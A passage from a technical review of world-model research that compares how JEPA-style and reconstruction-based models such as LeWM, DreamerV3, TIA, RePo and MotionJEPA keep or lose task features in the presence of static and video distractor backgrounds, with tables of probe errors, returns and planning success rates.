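If features evolve independently, the amount each one adds to the total doesn't depend on which others are in the set. If they also have the same entropy, the best set can be picked by ranking them, and the older accounts are correct. If their entropies differ, picking the best set is a knapsack problem, in which each feature has a fixed value and a fixed size.

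### A texture, a traffic light and a cyclist

Suppose a camera films a crossing and the latent holds two bits. Each paving stone is pale or dark and stays that way for the whole episode. The traffic light is red or green at random in each frame. The cyclist rides in the next frame if the light is green now and stops if it is red. A broken shop sign flickers at random and affects nothing. Each of these features takes one bit to encode.

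| Set of two features | Information about its own future | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paving stones | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Light and cyclist | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| Paving stone and cyclist | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| Paving stone and light | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| Shop sign and cyclist | 0 bits | 1 | 1 |

The cyclist, the light and the sign are each unpredictable from their own past, so ranking features individually can't separate them. But the current states of the cyclist and the light together give one bit of information about their next states, while those of the cyclist and the sign give none. Including the light adds one bit of aleatoric uncertainty about its next colour, but its current colour removes the one bit of leakage about the cyclist. Levy and colleagues call this cross-subsidisation, and conclude that an unpredictable feature can be worth encoding in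 the latent if it helps predict others.

The same arithmetic limits the subsidy. A one-bit feature that is random in every frame adds one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and removes at most one bit of leakage, so at best it breaks even. A paving stone always breaks even. In this example, a paving stone would therefore pair with the cyclist as well as the light does, and two paving stones beat every other pair, although Levy and colleagues predict that the light will be in the latent whenever the cyclist is. The light has an advantage only over competitors that are partly unpredictable.

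A fixed texture with enough detail therefore wins outright, even if it isn't prominent. Levy and colleagues cite an experiment by the Enigma Team, *The Obsessed Encoder* (2026), which added a small pattern to a JEPA's observations. The pattern took over most of the latent when it stayed fixed within each sequence, but the encoder ignored it when the team redrew it at every observation. Under the formula, a set made up entirely of a fixed pattern's details has the lowest possible total, however fine the details are. The formula takes into account how many bits the pattern can supply, but not how much of the image it covers.

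### Tests on collages of photographs

To test the theory, Levy and colleagues trained small JEPAs on collages of CIFAR-10 photographs that changed from frame to frame by known rules. They gave the latent only three coordinates, so that even these simple scenes would not fit, and used SIGReg to prevent collapse. They then used probes on the frozen latent to read the colour of a light or detect particular photographs, where chance accuracy was 50%. They did three training runs for most settings.

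One collage contained two photographs and a small patch that served as the traffic light, whose colour was random in every frame. Each transition replaced one of the photographs. The light determined which one with probability $q$, and a coin flip did otherwise, so the light indicated the photograph about to be replaced with probability $(1+q)/2$. As $q$ rose from 0 to 1, the light's colour became easier to read from the latent, although it remained just as unpredictable. A larger SIGReg weight weakened this effect.

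This is good evidence against ranking features by their own predictability. It is less reassuring about static features such as wood grain, because nothing that differed between these collages stayed fixed over time. Each photograph had a 50% chance of disappearing at every step, so the light was competing with features that were also uncertain.

A different collage had four photographs in two pairs, A/B and C/D. Within a pair, a photograph could be copied into its partner's position in the next frame. For A/B, the two copying probabilities were 100% and 60%, an average of 80%. For C/D, one was 90%, and Levy and colleagues raised the other from 60% to 100%, which took the pair's average from 75% to 95%. The probes read A/B better at the low end of this range and C/D better at the high end. The reversal occurred in all three runs at each of three SIGReg weights, although A/B had not changed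 and neither pair helped predict the other. Adding an irrelevant but very predictable process to a robot's surroundings could likewise push out features that the encoder used to store.

Levy and colleagues then enlarged the C/D group into a cycle of 4, 8 and 16 photographs, keeping its average copying probability at 93%, against 85% for A/B. Accuracy on the cycle fell with each enlargement, and at 16 photographs the probes read A/B better in all three runs. A latent of three numbers can't hold all 16 photographs, and one that encodes only some of them loses track of the cycle when it reaches the others. This evidence is weaker than in the other two tests. With a lower SIGReg weight, the reversal appeared in only one run of three. The photographs in the cycle also shrank from 90 pixels across to 32 as their number grew, so they may simply have been harder to encode.

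With wood grain, unlike the large cycle, an encoder can store any part without leakage, because each patch can be predicted from itself alone.

### Steering the choice

If features enter the latent in groups, rewarding one member should bring in the others. Levy and colleagues tested this on the two pairs by adding a small decoder that reconstructed a 4 by 4 pixel version of photograph C. At the largest weight, the probes read D almost as accurately as C at every copying probability, even though the decoder never had to reconstruct D. They ran each of these settings only once at the main SIGReg weight. A designer who can't write a loss for the feature that matters may be able to bring it into the latent with a loss for something it helps predict, or that helps predict it.

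They also kept the loss unchanged and gave the predictor photograph C as an extra input. D became easier to read when C was copied to it at least 75% of the time, and harder at 60%. But A also became easier to read and B harder. The theory assigns a value only to A and B as a pair, so it does not explain why they changed in opposite directions.

An action is also an extra input to the predictor, so Levy and colleagues suggest that a JEPA which receives actions should favour the features an agent can affect. They did not test real actions, and the results so far are discouraging. The JEPAs of Sobal and colleagues received the actions and still failed to keep the dot that the actions moved, and the models trained on DROID ended up making almost no use of their actions. Under the formula, even a perfectly controlled object scores only as high as a static background.

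### A cue that decides the reward

The light in the collages stayed in the latent because it helped predict something visible. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, studied a random cue that determines the reward but has no visible consequences. The images are 12 by 12 pixels. A 3 by 3 patch in one corner shows the cue, a single bit redrawn at every step, and anyone looking at the image would notice it immediately. Behind the patch, a pattern of stripes advances in a perfectly regular way. The agent earns a reward if its action matches the cue.

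A linear probe for the cue on a JEPA's latent had an accuracy of 0.51, where chance is 0.50. Three variants that also used the actions, either as an input to the predictor or as something to recover from the latents, reached 0.52. None of these latents had collapsed, since their effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, was between 38 and 42. A model that reconstructs the image kept the cue perfectly, as well as every irrelevant feature Pendharkar put in its place. The JEPA also kept the cue perfectly in another version of the scene, where the cue did not change within an episode. The cue was equally relevant in both versions, so the JEPA must have lost it because it was unpredictable.

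The set-level view explains this. The cue adds one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and removes no leakage, because nothing else in the image depends on it. The reward depends on the cue but is not part of the image.

It also explains why reward labels help. With them, the latent has to encode information about the reward, much as the decoder made it encode photograph C, and the cue predicts the reward. With labels on every transition, the probe's accuracy rose to 1.00, and the latent kept the features that affected the reward and dropped the rest. Labels on 5% of transitions also gave an accuracy of 1.00, while 2% gave 0.77 and 1% gave 0.72. Pendharkar counts a feature as retained when accuracy is above 0.75, so the often-quoted 2% figure refers to a partial recovery.

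Inverse dynamics can also preserve the cue if the recorded actions carry information about it. A model trained to recover the actions kept the cue perfectly when the agent in the training data mostly chose the rewarded action, but not when it chose randomly. Training on expert demonstrations may therefore preserve some features that training on random exploration would lose.

The per-feature and set-level views differ if the cue has a visible effect. Suppose a door opened in the next frame whenever the cue was bright. A ranking by individual predictability would still drop the cue, but under the set-level view the latent might keep the cue and the door together. The chance of that would be slim against Pendharkar's perfectly regular stripes, for the same reason that the traffic light can only tie with a paving stone. A door that opened ten frames later would help only if other features in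 the latent carried the information in between, because the formula covers only one step ahead.

In Pendharkar's experiment, enlarging the latent from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the probe's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56, although the image has just 144 pixels. This result fits less well with Levy and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the latent is too small for the scene. A feature can therefore disappear without competition for space. The likely reason is that encoding an unpredictable bit raises the prediction loss whatever the latent's size, and the encoder can fill the spare coordinates with increasingly fine functions of the stripes.

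The other result concerns a bit that the agent's actions switch on and off. The current bit and the action determine the next bit exactly, so a predictor that receives the action could store the bit without adding prediction error. The action-conditioned JEPA still lost it (accuracy 0.51), and a version with an inverse-dynamics head recovered it in one of three runs. This is consistent with the formula, which ranks the bit and the stripes equally, but it is evidence against the suggestion that supplying actions makes a JEPA favour what the agent controls.

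Pendharkar notes that these are tiny synthetic scenes, and that they show the failure can happen and why, but not how common it is. The experiments also involve no planning.

### When the latent recovers every variable

Under some conditions nothing gets lost. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that LeJEPA, the training method that introduced SIGReg, recovers all the variables behind the images. They assume a world with $N$ independent variables, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, which change from one frame to the next by

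$$z_{t+1} = \rho\, z_t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise, independent for each variable. The correlation $\rho$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and is the same for every variable. The latent has exactly $N$ coordinates and matches SIGReg's Gaussian target. There is no predictor and there are no actions; training simply pulls the latents of consecutive frames together. The loss is then at least $2(1-\rho)N$, and it reaches this minimum only if the latent is a rotation or reflection of the true variables.

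Nonlinear functions of a Gaussian variable lose correlation between frames faster than linear ones. A linear function of the variables has a correlation of $\rho$ between frames, a purely quadratic one $\rho^2$, and a purely cubic one $\rho^3$. Any nonlinearity in the encoding therefore lowers the correlation and raises the loss, so the best $N$ uncorrelated coordinates are all linear, and together they span all $N$ variables. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds whose variables are independent and stationary and change with additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery.

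None of this depends on whether a variable is relevant to the task. If the brightness of the table is one of the $N$ variables and drifts at the same rate as the block, the latent will contain both in full. Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning in such a latent gives the same plans as planning with the true variables, provided that rotations leave the cost unchanged. The true variables include the table's brightness, so this guarantee does not help a planner ignore it.

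A slow nuisance feature breaks the condition that all variables share one $\rho$. Suppose the brightness has a correlation of 0.99 between frames and the block's position 0.9. A quadratic function of the brightness then has a correlation of 0.98, well above the block's, and every power up to the tenth also stays above it. If the regulariser requires only uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, the best two-coordinate latent contains the brightness and a quadratic function of it, and no information about the block. An exact Gaussian constraint rules out this pair, because its values lie on a parabola, but it doesn't stop the latent from encoding a feature that never changes within an episode. Such a feature has $\rho = 1$, which the theorem excludes, and the background encoder of Zhang and colleagues matches the Gaussian target perfectly.

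Klindt and colleagues' own experiment with Reacher, a two-jointed arm, shows that recovery can depend heavily on the training pairs. They trained encoders with a latent of two numbers, one for each joint. When they trained on artificial pairs of frames that satisfied the theorem's conditions, with $\rho = 0.99$, a linear readout explained 95% of the variance in the joint angles. When they used pairs from recorded trajectories, the results varied greatly with how far apart the two frames were.

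| Frames between the pair | Correlation of joint 1 | Correlation of joint 2 | Variance explained, joint 1 | Variance explained, joint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 71% | none |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 80% | 78% |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.963 | 63% | 87% |

When the two observations were one frame apart, the latent kept the slower joint and lost the faster one, although the task needs both. At 16 frames apart, the order was reversed, so speed can't be the only cause. The recorded angles are also far from Gaussian and wrap around at the joint limits. The dependence on the interval fits Levy and colleagues' point that what counts as slow depends on the time between observations, and that a model can keep a feature at one frame rate and drop it at another.

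Adding a learned predictor hardly changed recovery in the Gaussian world (0.988 with a small neural network, 0.989 without), but Klindt and colleagues leave actions to future work. If a model isn't given a robot's actions, a block that the robot pushes around looks like a variable with a low $\rho$, which puts it at a disadvantage to anything that stays still.

They also tried latents with fewer coordinates than the eight true variables. The encoder kept as many variables as it had coordinates and recovered the rest poorly, instead of storing a blurred version of all eight. Which variables it keeps is an open question in their setting, where all eight are equally predictable and so also tie under Levy and colleagues' formula. If one variable is slower than the others, the formula ranks it first.

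## Why models that reconstruct the image struggle with moving backgrounds

A model that reconstructs each image from its latent must store objects as well as the background to minimise its loss, because a missing object leaves an error in the picture. The reconstructing model in Pendharkar's experiment kept the reward cue for this reason, but it also kept every irrelevant feature. A large moving background contains far more irrelevant detail than a small latent can hold.

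### Pixel error and predictability

The best-known models that reconstruct the image belong to Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning agents. Dreamer learns from rewards, unlike the goal-image planners described so far. It also chooses each action with a policy, a network trained on rollouts of its world model, instead of searching for action sequences.

In DreamerV3, the latent has two parts: a memory $h_t$ of earlier latents and actions, and a random vector $z_t$ that adds information from the current image $o_t$. The model minimises

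$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)}_{\text{image}} \; \underbrace{-\ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)}_{\text{reward}} \; + \; \beta\, \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big]}_{\text{predictability}}.$$

A further term, omitted here, trains the model to predict whether the episode continues. If the decoder treats each colour value as a Gaussian with unit variance, the image term is half the squared difference between the real and reconstructed images, summed over all values, plus a constant. The last term keeps the latent predictable. The model predicts $z_t$ twice, once from memory alone ($p$) and once after seeing the image ($q$). The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the image changed the prediction, so it is zero when the image contains nothing new.

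At 64 by 64 pixels, the image has 12,288 colour values, while the reward is a single number. Each region therefore counts in the image term roughly in proportion to its area. *STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test scene called NoisyShape, in which a coloured shape appears in front of frames from natural videos. The smallest triangle covers 53 of the 4,096 pixels. If the average error per pixel is the same everywhere, reducing the background error by 1.3% lowers the image term as much as drawing a missing triangle.

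How much a background raises the loss also depends on how it changes. As with a JEPA, a static background enters the latent only if it differs between episodes. Even then, it raises the KL term mainly in the first frame, because the memory predicts it afterwards. A video background brings new detail in every frame, so the model must either encode that detail, which raises the KL term each time, or leave it out, which causes a large image error.

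A latent can contain a lot of static background and still support good control. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 to control a robot arm in front of real indoor scenes, drawn from a pool of 88 and fixed for each episode. About 41% of a frame's nearest neighbours in latent space showed the same room, compared with about 1% expected for an encoder that ignored the room. DreamerV3 still performed as well as their method for discarding backgrounds. On turning a faucet, a version with a fifteenth of the parameters scored 105, while the larger one scored 851, so a small network may lack the capacity to encode both the background and what the task requires. Part of that difference may be unrelated to backgrounds, since a larger network could help in plain scenes too.

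Models that predict in latent space have the opposite weakness. In the moving-dot experiments, both JEPAs tolerated changing noise but failed on fixed backgrounds that the reconstructing model could handle. In *CF-JEPA* (2026), LeWM failed even with the fewest distractors added to the scene.

### How the object disappears

In NoisyShape, the agent's actions change the shape, its size and its colour. The shape's position and the background video frame are chosen at random at every step, so storing them does not help to predict the next image. After training DreamerV3 there, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues found that probes could read the position almost exactly, with a squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.071 for a constant guess. The probes identified the shape only 69% of the time. After 15 steps of imagined rollout, that fell to 29%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, while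 accuracy for colour stayed above 99%.

The number of pixels affected may explain why colour was preserved but shape was lost. A wrong colour or position makes most of the object's pixels wrong, but drawing a pentagon as a circle affects only those near the edge.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, saw the same loss of outline in more complex bodies. When they placed videos behind simulated walkers and hoppers, Dreamer's reconstructed images showed the background but missed the agent's full posture. They also trained Dreamer at half, normal and double size to make a simulated cheetah run. Model size hardly affected returns with a plain background, but with a complex one, returns were much lower and rose with each increase in size. The cheetah was no harder to describe than before, so Fu and colleagues concluded that Dreamer was using the extra capacity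 for the background.

### Returns with and without distractors

Most of these experiments use the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical tasks such as walking or balancing a pole. The return is the total reward in an episode, up to 1,000. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) adds random colour changes, video backgrounds and a moving camera. In its first tests, agents without a world model tolerated colour changes fairly well even without training on them, but found combinations of distractors especially hard.

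The newest comparisons show that background video still greatly reduces DreamerV3's performance. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues played video clips in the background, either in order or as shuffled frames. They also tested R2-Dreamer, which replaces the decoder with an objective that reduces redundancy in the latent.

| Task | DreamerV3, plain | DreamerV3, video in order | DreamerV3, shuffled frames | R2-Dreamer, video in order | R2-Dreamer, shuffled frames |
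|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 954 | 327 | 517 | 936 | 158 |
| Walker Run | 750 | 95 | 191 | 472 | 57 |
| Cheetah Run | 895 | 73 | 213 | 427 | 150 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 840 | 160 | 144 | 652 | 140 |
| Finger Spin | 555 | 218 | 391 | 600 | 98 |
| Ball-in-cup Catch | 965 | 118 | 23 | 359 | 239 |

DreamerV3 did worse with ordered video than with shuffled frames on four of the six tasks, despite three times as much training. The KL term is a likely reason, because it penalizes storing shuffled frames, which the memory cannot predict, more than storing video that changes gradually.

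Removing the image reconstruction loss does not by itself make a model tolerant of random noise, because tolerance also depends on the loss that replaces it. R2-Dreamer, which has no decoder, handled ordered video well but did worse than DreamerV3 on shuffled frames in five of six tasks.

The damage varies greatly between tasks. In *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026), a random video frame at every step cut DreamerV3's mean return over six tasks from 777 to 397. The return on Walker Stand barely changed, from 977 to 966, while the return on Hopper Hop fell from 266 to 0.7.

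Freed and colleagues provide better evidence about the cause because they changed the loss and kept the architecture the same. On the Distracting Control Suite, their model had a mean return of 701 when trained to predict rewards and the next latent, and 417 when trained to reconstruct pixels. DreamerV3 reached 277. But reconstruction scored only slightly lower on Cheetah Run (469 against 489) and scored higher on Walker Walk (639 against 574), and they do not establish when it remains competitive.

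*DMC-VB* (2024) provides a dataset with visual distractors for agents that learn from recordings instead of their own trials. Policies trained to imitate the recorded actions did much worse with distractors than without them. Pretraining the encoder did not help, whether or not the pretraining involved generating images.

TD-MPC has no decoder and trains its latent to predict the value of a state, meaning the total reward expected from there on. Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023, *RePo*) found that video backgrounds also hurt its performance, and they point out that its loss does nothing to remove irrelevant information. They tested the original version, not its successor TD-MPC2.

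### One model for the task and another for the distractors

Fu and colleagues' remedy, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), lets the background into a second latent that the policy never sees. A task model produces the latent $s_t^+$ and a distractor model produces $s_t^-$. Each draws its own image, and a learned mask $M_t$, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, blends the two:

$$\hat o_t = M_t \odot \hat o_t^+ + (1 - M_t) \odot \hat o_t^-.$$

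The task model has to predict the reward. A small network also learns to predict the reward from $s_t^-$, and the distractor model is trained to make it fail. With only these objectives, the distractor model could encode nothing while the task model reconstructed the whole image, which would make the method equivalent to Dreamer. An additional loss therefore trains the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image by itself.

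TIA beat Dreamer on the tasks with video backgrounds, but Fu and colleagues had to tune the weights of the last two losses for each task in the control suite. If image reconstruction is weighted too heavily, the distractor model also models the agent's body. The risk is greatest early in training, when a random policy earns too little reward for the adversarial loss to be effective.

Distractors that resemble the agent can cause TIA's two models to swap roles. *AD3* (2024) traces this to the additional loss, which assumes that the background covers most of the image. That assumption fails when a second walker appears beside the first, because both take up the same amount of space. TIA also fails when the camera shakes, because the body and the background move together and no mask can separate the motion from either.

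### Splitting by controllability and reward

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) classifies features by whether actions can change them and whether they affect the reward, much as the wooden-table example did. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards.) The paper also notes that a feature can affect the reward without affecting the best action. For example, if the goal is to let in sunlight, the weather changes how much light comes in, but opening the curtain is the right action in any weather.

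The version they used in their main experiments has two latents. The predictor for $x$ receives the actions, while the one for $y$ receives only the previous $y$. Both latents help to redraw the image, and the predicted reward is the sum of a part from $x$ and a part from $y$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha \left( \mathrm{KL}_x + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}_y \right), \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1,$$

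where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ covers the errors in both image and reward. With $\beta$ below one, information costs less in $y$ than in $x$, so anything that evolves without the agent tends to move into $y$. The policy sees only $x$.

This split can separate features that share the same pixels. In one scene, a robot presses a button that tints a television green, and its reward depends on how green the picture is. The model kept the tint in $x$ and moved the programme on the screen into $y$, while TIA did not separate the two.

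Requiring the rewards to add is also the main restriction. Weather can go into $y$ because it adds the same amount of light whatever the person does, but a traffic light has to stay in $x$ because the reward for driving on depends on the combination of signal and action.

Wang and colleagues averaged returns over Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Reacher Easy. "Sensor noise" here means that the brightness of a patch of the video disturbs the reward.

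| Condition | Dreamer | TIA | Denoised MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 849 | 770 | 801 |
| Video background | 228 | 407 | 598 |
| Video and sensor noise | 212 | 261 | 563 |
| Video and camera shake | 99 | 152 | 254 |

Denoised MDP still lost about two thirds of its return when the camera shook. Its advantage over Dreamer has also been hard to reproduce. In the 2026 tests by Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, Denoised MDP with its recommended settings scored below DreamerV3 on four of six tasks with ordered video and on five with shuffled frames. These tests used different videos and a newer Dreamer, so they do not contradict the original results, but they suggest that the method needs tuning for each setting.

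### Replacing the decoder

*DreamerPro* (Deng, Jang and Ahn, 2022) removes the decoder and uses prototypes, a set of learned reference vectors that sort images into groups, much as clustering does. It also trains the prototypes on the world model's memory, so that the groups reflect how scenes develop over time. DreamerPro outperformed agents based on contrastive losses when backgrounds were complex, and it matched Dreamer on plain tasks. However, the prototype loss does not use the reward. A background that stays the same throughout an episode is an easy way to sort images, so some prototypes could end up representing the background.

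RePo deletes the image term and keeps the other two. It looks for the latent that best predicts the reward within a fixed budget $\epsilon$ for information from the images:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E} \sum_t \ln q(r_t \mid z_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})\,\big\|\,q(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\,\big] \le \epsilon.$$

Here $p$ is the guess that uses the new image and $q$ is the guess without it. Encoding a television in the background would use up the budget in every frame without improving the predicted reward, so the best latent leaves it out. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a wheeled robot that had to cross a furnished room past two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps of experience, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts and Dreamer in none.

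RePo depends heavily on the choice of $\epsilon$, and its model must be retrained if the reward changes. It can also still fail when the scene's appearance changes. Zhu and colleagues addressed this by retraining only the encoder, using ten pairs of matching trajectories from the old and new scenes. Performance almost recovered within 50,000 steps.

With static backgrounds, these special designs may do no better than a good modern Dreamer. Freed and colleagues list the following returns on the indoor scenes described above after 100,000 training steps.

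| Method | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|
| TIA | 274 | 47 |
| Denoised MDP | 155 | 71 |
| RePo | 83 | 92 |
| DreamerV3 (10.5 million parameters) | 607 | 851 |

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, when RePo learned such tasks faster than the original Dreamer. The new comparison is imperfect because the scores for the three older designs come from *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), and those designs build on earlier versions of Dreamer.

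### Redrawing only part of the image

Recent designs keep the decoder but limit what it reconstructs. TaskSense predicts from the previous latent which parts of the next image to attend to, and reconstructs only those. An inverse-dynamics loss trains it to favour regions that reveal the action. With random video frames as distractors, Islam and Huber measured a mean return of 490 for TaskSense and 397 for DreamerV3. Without distractors, TaskSense scored 708, below DreamerV3's 777.

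STARWM also chooses regions by attention, but a second stream, which the policy never uses, reconstructs the rest of the image. An inverse-dynamics loss and a contrastive loss train the attention, and the pixel error has no influence on it. When Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues let the pixel error influence the attention, the return on Walker Walk with shuffled frames fell from 873 to 181. On Cheetah Run, the attention spread almost evenly over the whole image. This is what one would expect if pixel error gives more weight to large areas, although the change also let the dynamics model influence the attention.

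The contrastive loss takes its negatives mostly from other episodes, which brings back the preference for slow features. This preference is useful in Reacher, where an arm has to touch a stationary target, because it keeps the target in the latent. STARWM achieved a return of 690 when the frames of the background video were shuffled. When they were in order, the background was also consistent enough to satisfy the loss, the latent stopped encoding the target, and the return fell to 391. Also training the attention to predict rewards raised the return to 789, but DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWM have no rewards to train on.

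## What a static background in the training data does to planning

Sobal and colleagues showed that a fixed background can displace a moving dot from a JEPA's latent, but they did not plan with those latents. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) probed LeWM's latents on three simple games, then tested its planning with a wood texture behind the four standard planning tasks. With this background, LeWM performed about as well as random actions.

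### Pong, Dino and Golf

In Pong, the actions move both bats, a ball flies between them, and the score changes only when a player misses. In Dino, a dinosaur jumps over cacti while clouds drift past. The sky stays one colour, and a row of hearts shows the remaining lives. In Golf, the actions steer a ball past moving bars and a turning cross on a wooden surface. Each game has only six to eight state variables, not counting velocities, and the latent has 192 coordinates, so a missing feature can't be explained by the latent being too small for the state.

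Karmann and colleagues trained each model on ten million episodes of four frames. They drew starting states and actions at random so that a probe could not, for example, predict a bat's position from the ball's. They used a fairly large network as the probe because they wanted to know whether a feature was present at all, however awkwardly encoded. An error of 1 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average.

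| Feature | Untrained encoder | LeWM | LeWM, tuned | LeWM-Flat, tuned | Inverse dynamics | MotionJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: score | 0.115 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 1.002 | 0.004 |
| Pong: bats | 0.093 | 1.002 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Pong: ball | 0.143 | 0.999 | 0.163 | 0.012 | 1.001 | 0.005 |
| Dino: sky | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.004 |
| Dino: hearts | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.787 | 0.006 |
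| Dino: clouds | 0.535 | 0.248 | 0.059 | 0.498 | 1.075 | 0.037 |
| Dino: cactus | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.990 | 0.650 | 0.434 | 0.011 |
| Dino: dinosaur | 0.116 | 0.983 | 0.751 | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| Golf: wood | 0.653 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.377 | 1.003 | 0.033 |
| Golf: cross | 0.296 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 0.059 | 0.986 | 0.083 |
| Golf: bars | 0.857 | 1.002 | 1.001 | 0.317 | 1.000 | 0.095 |
| Golf: ball | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.909 | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.033 |

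LeWM encoded the Pong score almost perfectly but lost the position of the ball. The probe could still find the ball with an error of 0.143 when the encoder had random weights, so training removed information that was available at the start. LeWM also lost the positions of the bats, although its predictor receives the actions that move them.

Karmann and colleagues trained a probe alongside the model on Dino. The sky and the hearts became readable within about 10,000 steps and stayed readable. The probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 by step 5,000, but rose back to 1.0 by step 20,000 and never recovered. The training loss did not show this change. The early fall may be due more to the probe's training than to the encoder's, since the probe also starts untrained and can reach an error of 0.116 even with a random encoder. The probe's training can't explain the later rise, though.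 That rise would be expected if the encoder drops moving features before the predictor has learned to handle them, but the curves don't show the predictor's progress separately.

Tuning the SIGReg weight repaired much of the damage in Pong but little elsewhere. Karmann and colleagues tried ten weights between 0.1 and 100 for each game (the default is 0.09). In Pong, the best weight was 100, the largest they tried, and it cut the average error from 0.658 to 0.061. But the ball was no easier to read from the tuned encoder than from the untrained one. In Dino, the average error fell from 0.394 to 0.282, but the cactus and most of the dinosaur were still missing. In Golf, the error barely changed (0.763 to 0.760). They chose the best weight for each game by probing for the true state, which a designer without labels could not do.

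A moving object can also dominate the latents. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM on a scene without texture, where the agent has to steer a red ball to a target while avoiding a white ball that bounces around by itself. Distances between latents correlated with differences in the white ball's position (0.40) but not with differences in the red ball's (−0.001), even though SIGReg had kept the latents well spread. The latents might still encode the red ball's position in a way that this correlation doesn't detect, but the planner's goal cost is also a distance between latents, so it would miss the position too.

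### Regularising across time

LeWM applies SIGReg separately at each time step, which leaves change within an episode unconstrained. Maes and colleagues noticed that the paths of LeWM's latents become straighter during training. They attributed this to the missing constraint and suspected that straighter paths help planning. This may well be true on a plain background, but the missing constraint also allows the background encoder.

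One obvious fix is to include time in the regulariser. LeWM-Flat tests all frames of all episodes together, which penalises latents that repeat within an episode. After tuning, it recovered everything in Pong and the dinosaur in Dino, but it still lost most of the cactus and part of every feature in Golf except the cross. LeWM-Time applies the test only along time, within each episode. After tuning, it encoded Dino's cactus and dinosaur almost perfectly (0.005 and 0.003) but lost the sky, hearts and clouds. On Golf it encoded almost nothing.

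Forcing latents to vary over time also bends their paths. Karmann and colleagues moved each game's state in a straight line between two random points and compared the length of the latent's path with the direct distance between its ends. For the tuned LeWM-Flat, the path was about 22 times the direct distance in Pong and 27 times in Golf. The ratio was about 8 in both games for the tuned LeWM and about 3 for MotionJEPA. A winding path is a drawback for a planner that scores candidates by their direct distance to the goal, because that distance can grow while the scene is getting closer to the goal.

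### Wood grain behind the planning tasks

For the planning test, Karmann and colleagues gave each trajectory its own crop of a wood-texture image, which stayed fixed throughout. On PushT and TwoRoom, the wood replaced the white pixels. On Reacher and Cube, it replaced background regions identified by a pixel-by-pixel median over the training data. The models trained on these scenes, and a goal image taken from the same trajectory as the start should show the same crop. Because the appearance does not shift after training, the test concerns feature suppression.

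The planner was CEM with LeWM's usual settings. For goals 50 steps away, the robot carried out a 25-step plan and then replanned for the remaining 25 steps. The inverse-dynamics baseline predicts the action from the difference between consecutive latents, as in *Delta-JEPA* (2026). Each cell gives the percentage success rate at 25 steps, then at 50.

| Model | Cube | PushT | Reacher | TwoRoom | Mean |
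|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 43.6 / 24.4 | 4.0 / 2.4 | 5.2 / 2.0 | 28.8 / 18.4 | 20.4 / 11.8 |
| LeWM-Flat | 55.2 / 42.4 | 14.4 / 2.0 | 49.2 / 60.4 | 48.0 / 22.8 | 41.7 / 31.9 |
| Inverse dynamics | 76.0 / 53.2 | 83.6 / 26.0 | 49.2 / 62.0 | 100.0 / 96.0 | 77.2 / 59.3 |
| MotionJEPA | 78.0 / 63.2 | 78.4 / 28.0 | 71.2 / 98.0 | 99.6 / 92.0 | 81.8 / 70.3 |
| MotionJEPA without SIGReg on the latent | 60.4 / 48.0 | 76.8 / 21.2 | 24.8 / 33.6 | 99.6 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 49.2 |
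| MotionJEPA with inverse dynamics | 80.8 / 61.2 | 82.4 / 29.6 | 82.4 / 98.4 | 100.0 / 97.2 | 86.4 / 71.6 |

All these rates are multiples of 0.4, which suggests 250 attempts per rate and a standard error of up to about three points. MotionJEPA's lead over inverse dynamics at 25 steps comes entirely from Reacher, since inverse dynamics did slightly better on PushT. Most models did better on Reacher at 50 steps than at 25, perhaps because the second plan could correct the first.

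LeWM-Flat doubled LeWM's mean success, but pooling frames over time may not explain the whole gain. LeWM-Flat used a SIGReg weight of 1.0, taken from the search on the games, while LeWM kept its default of 0.09. In Pong, a larger weight had helped LeWM considerably without any pooling.

### LeWM on plain backgrounds

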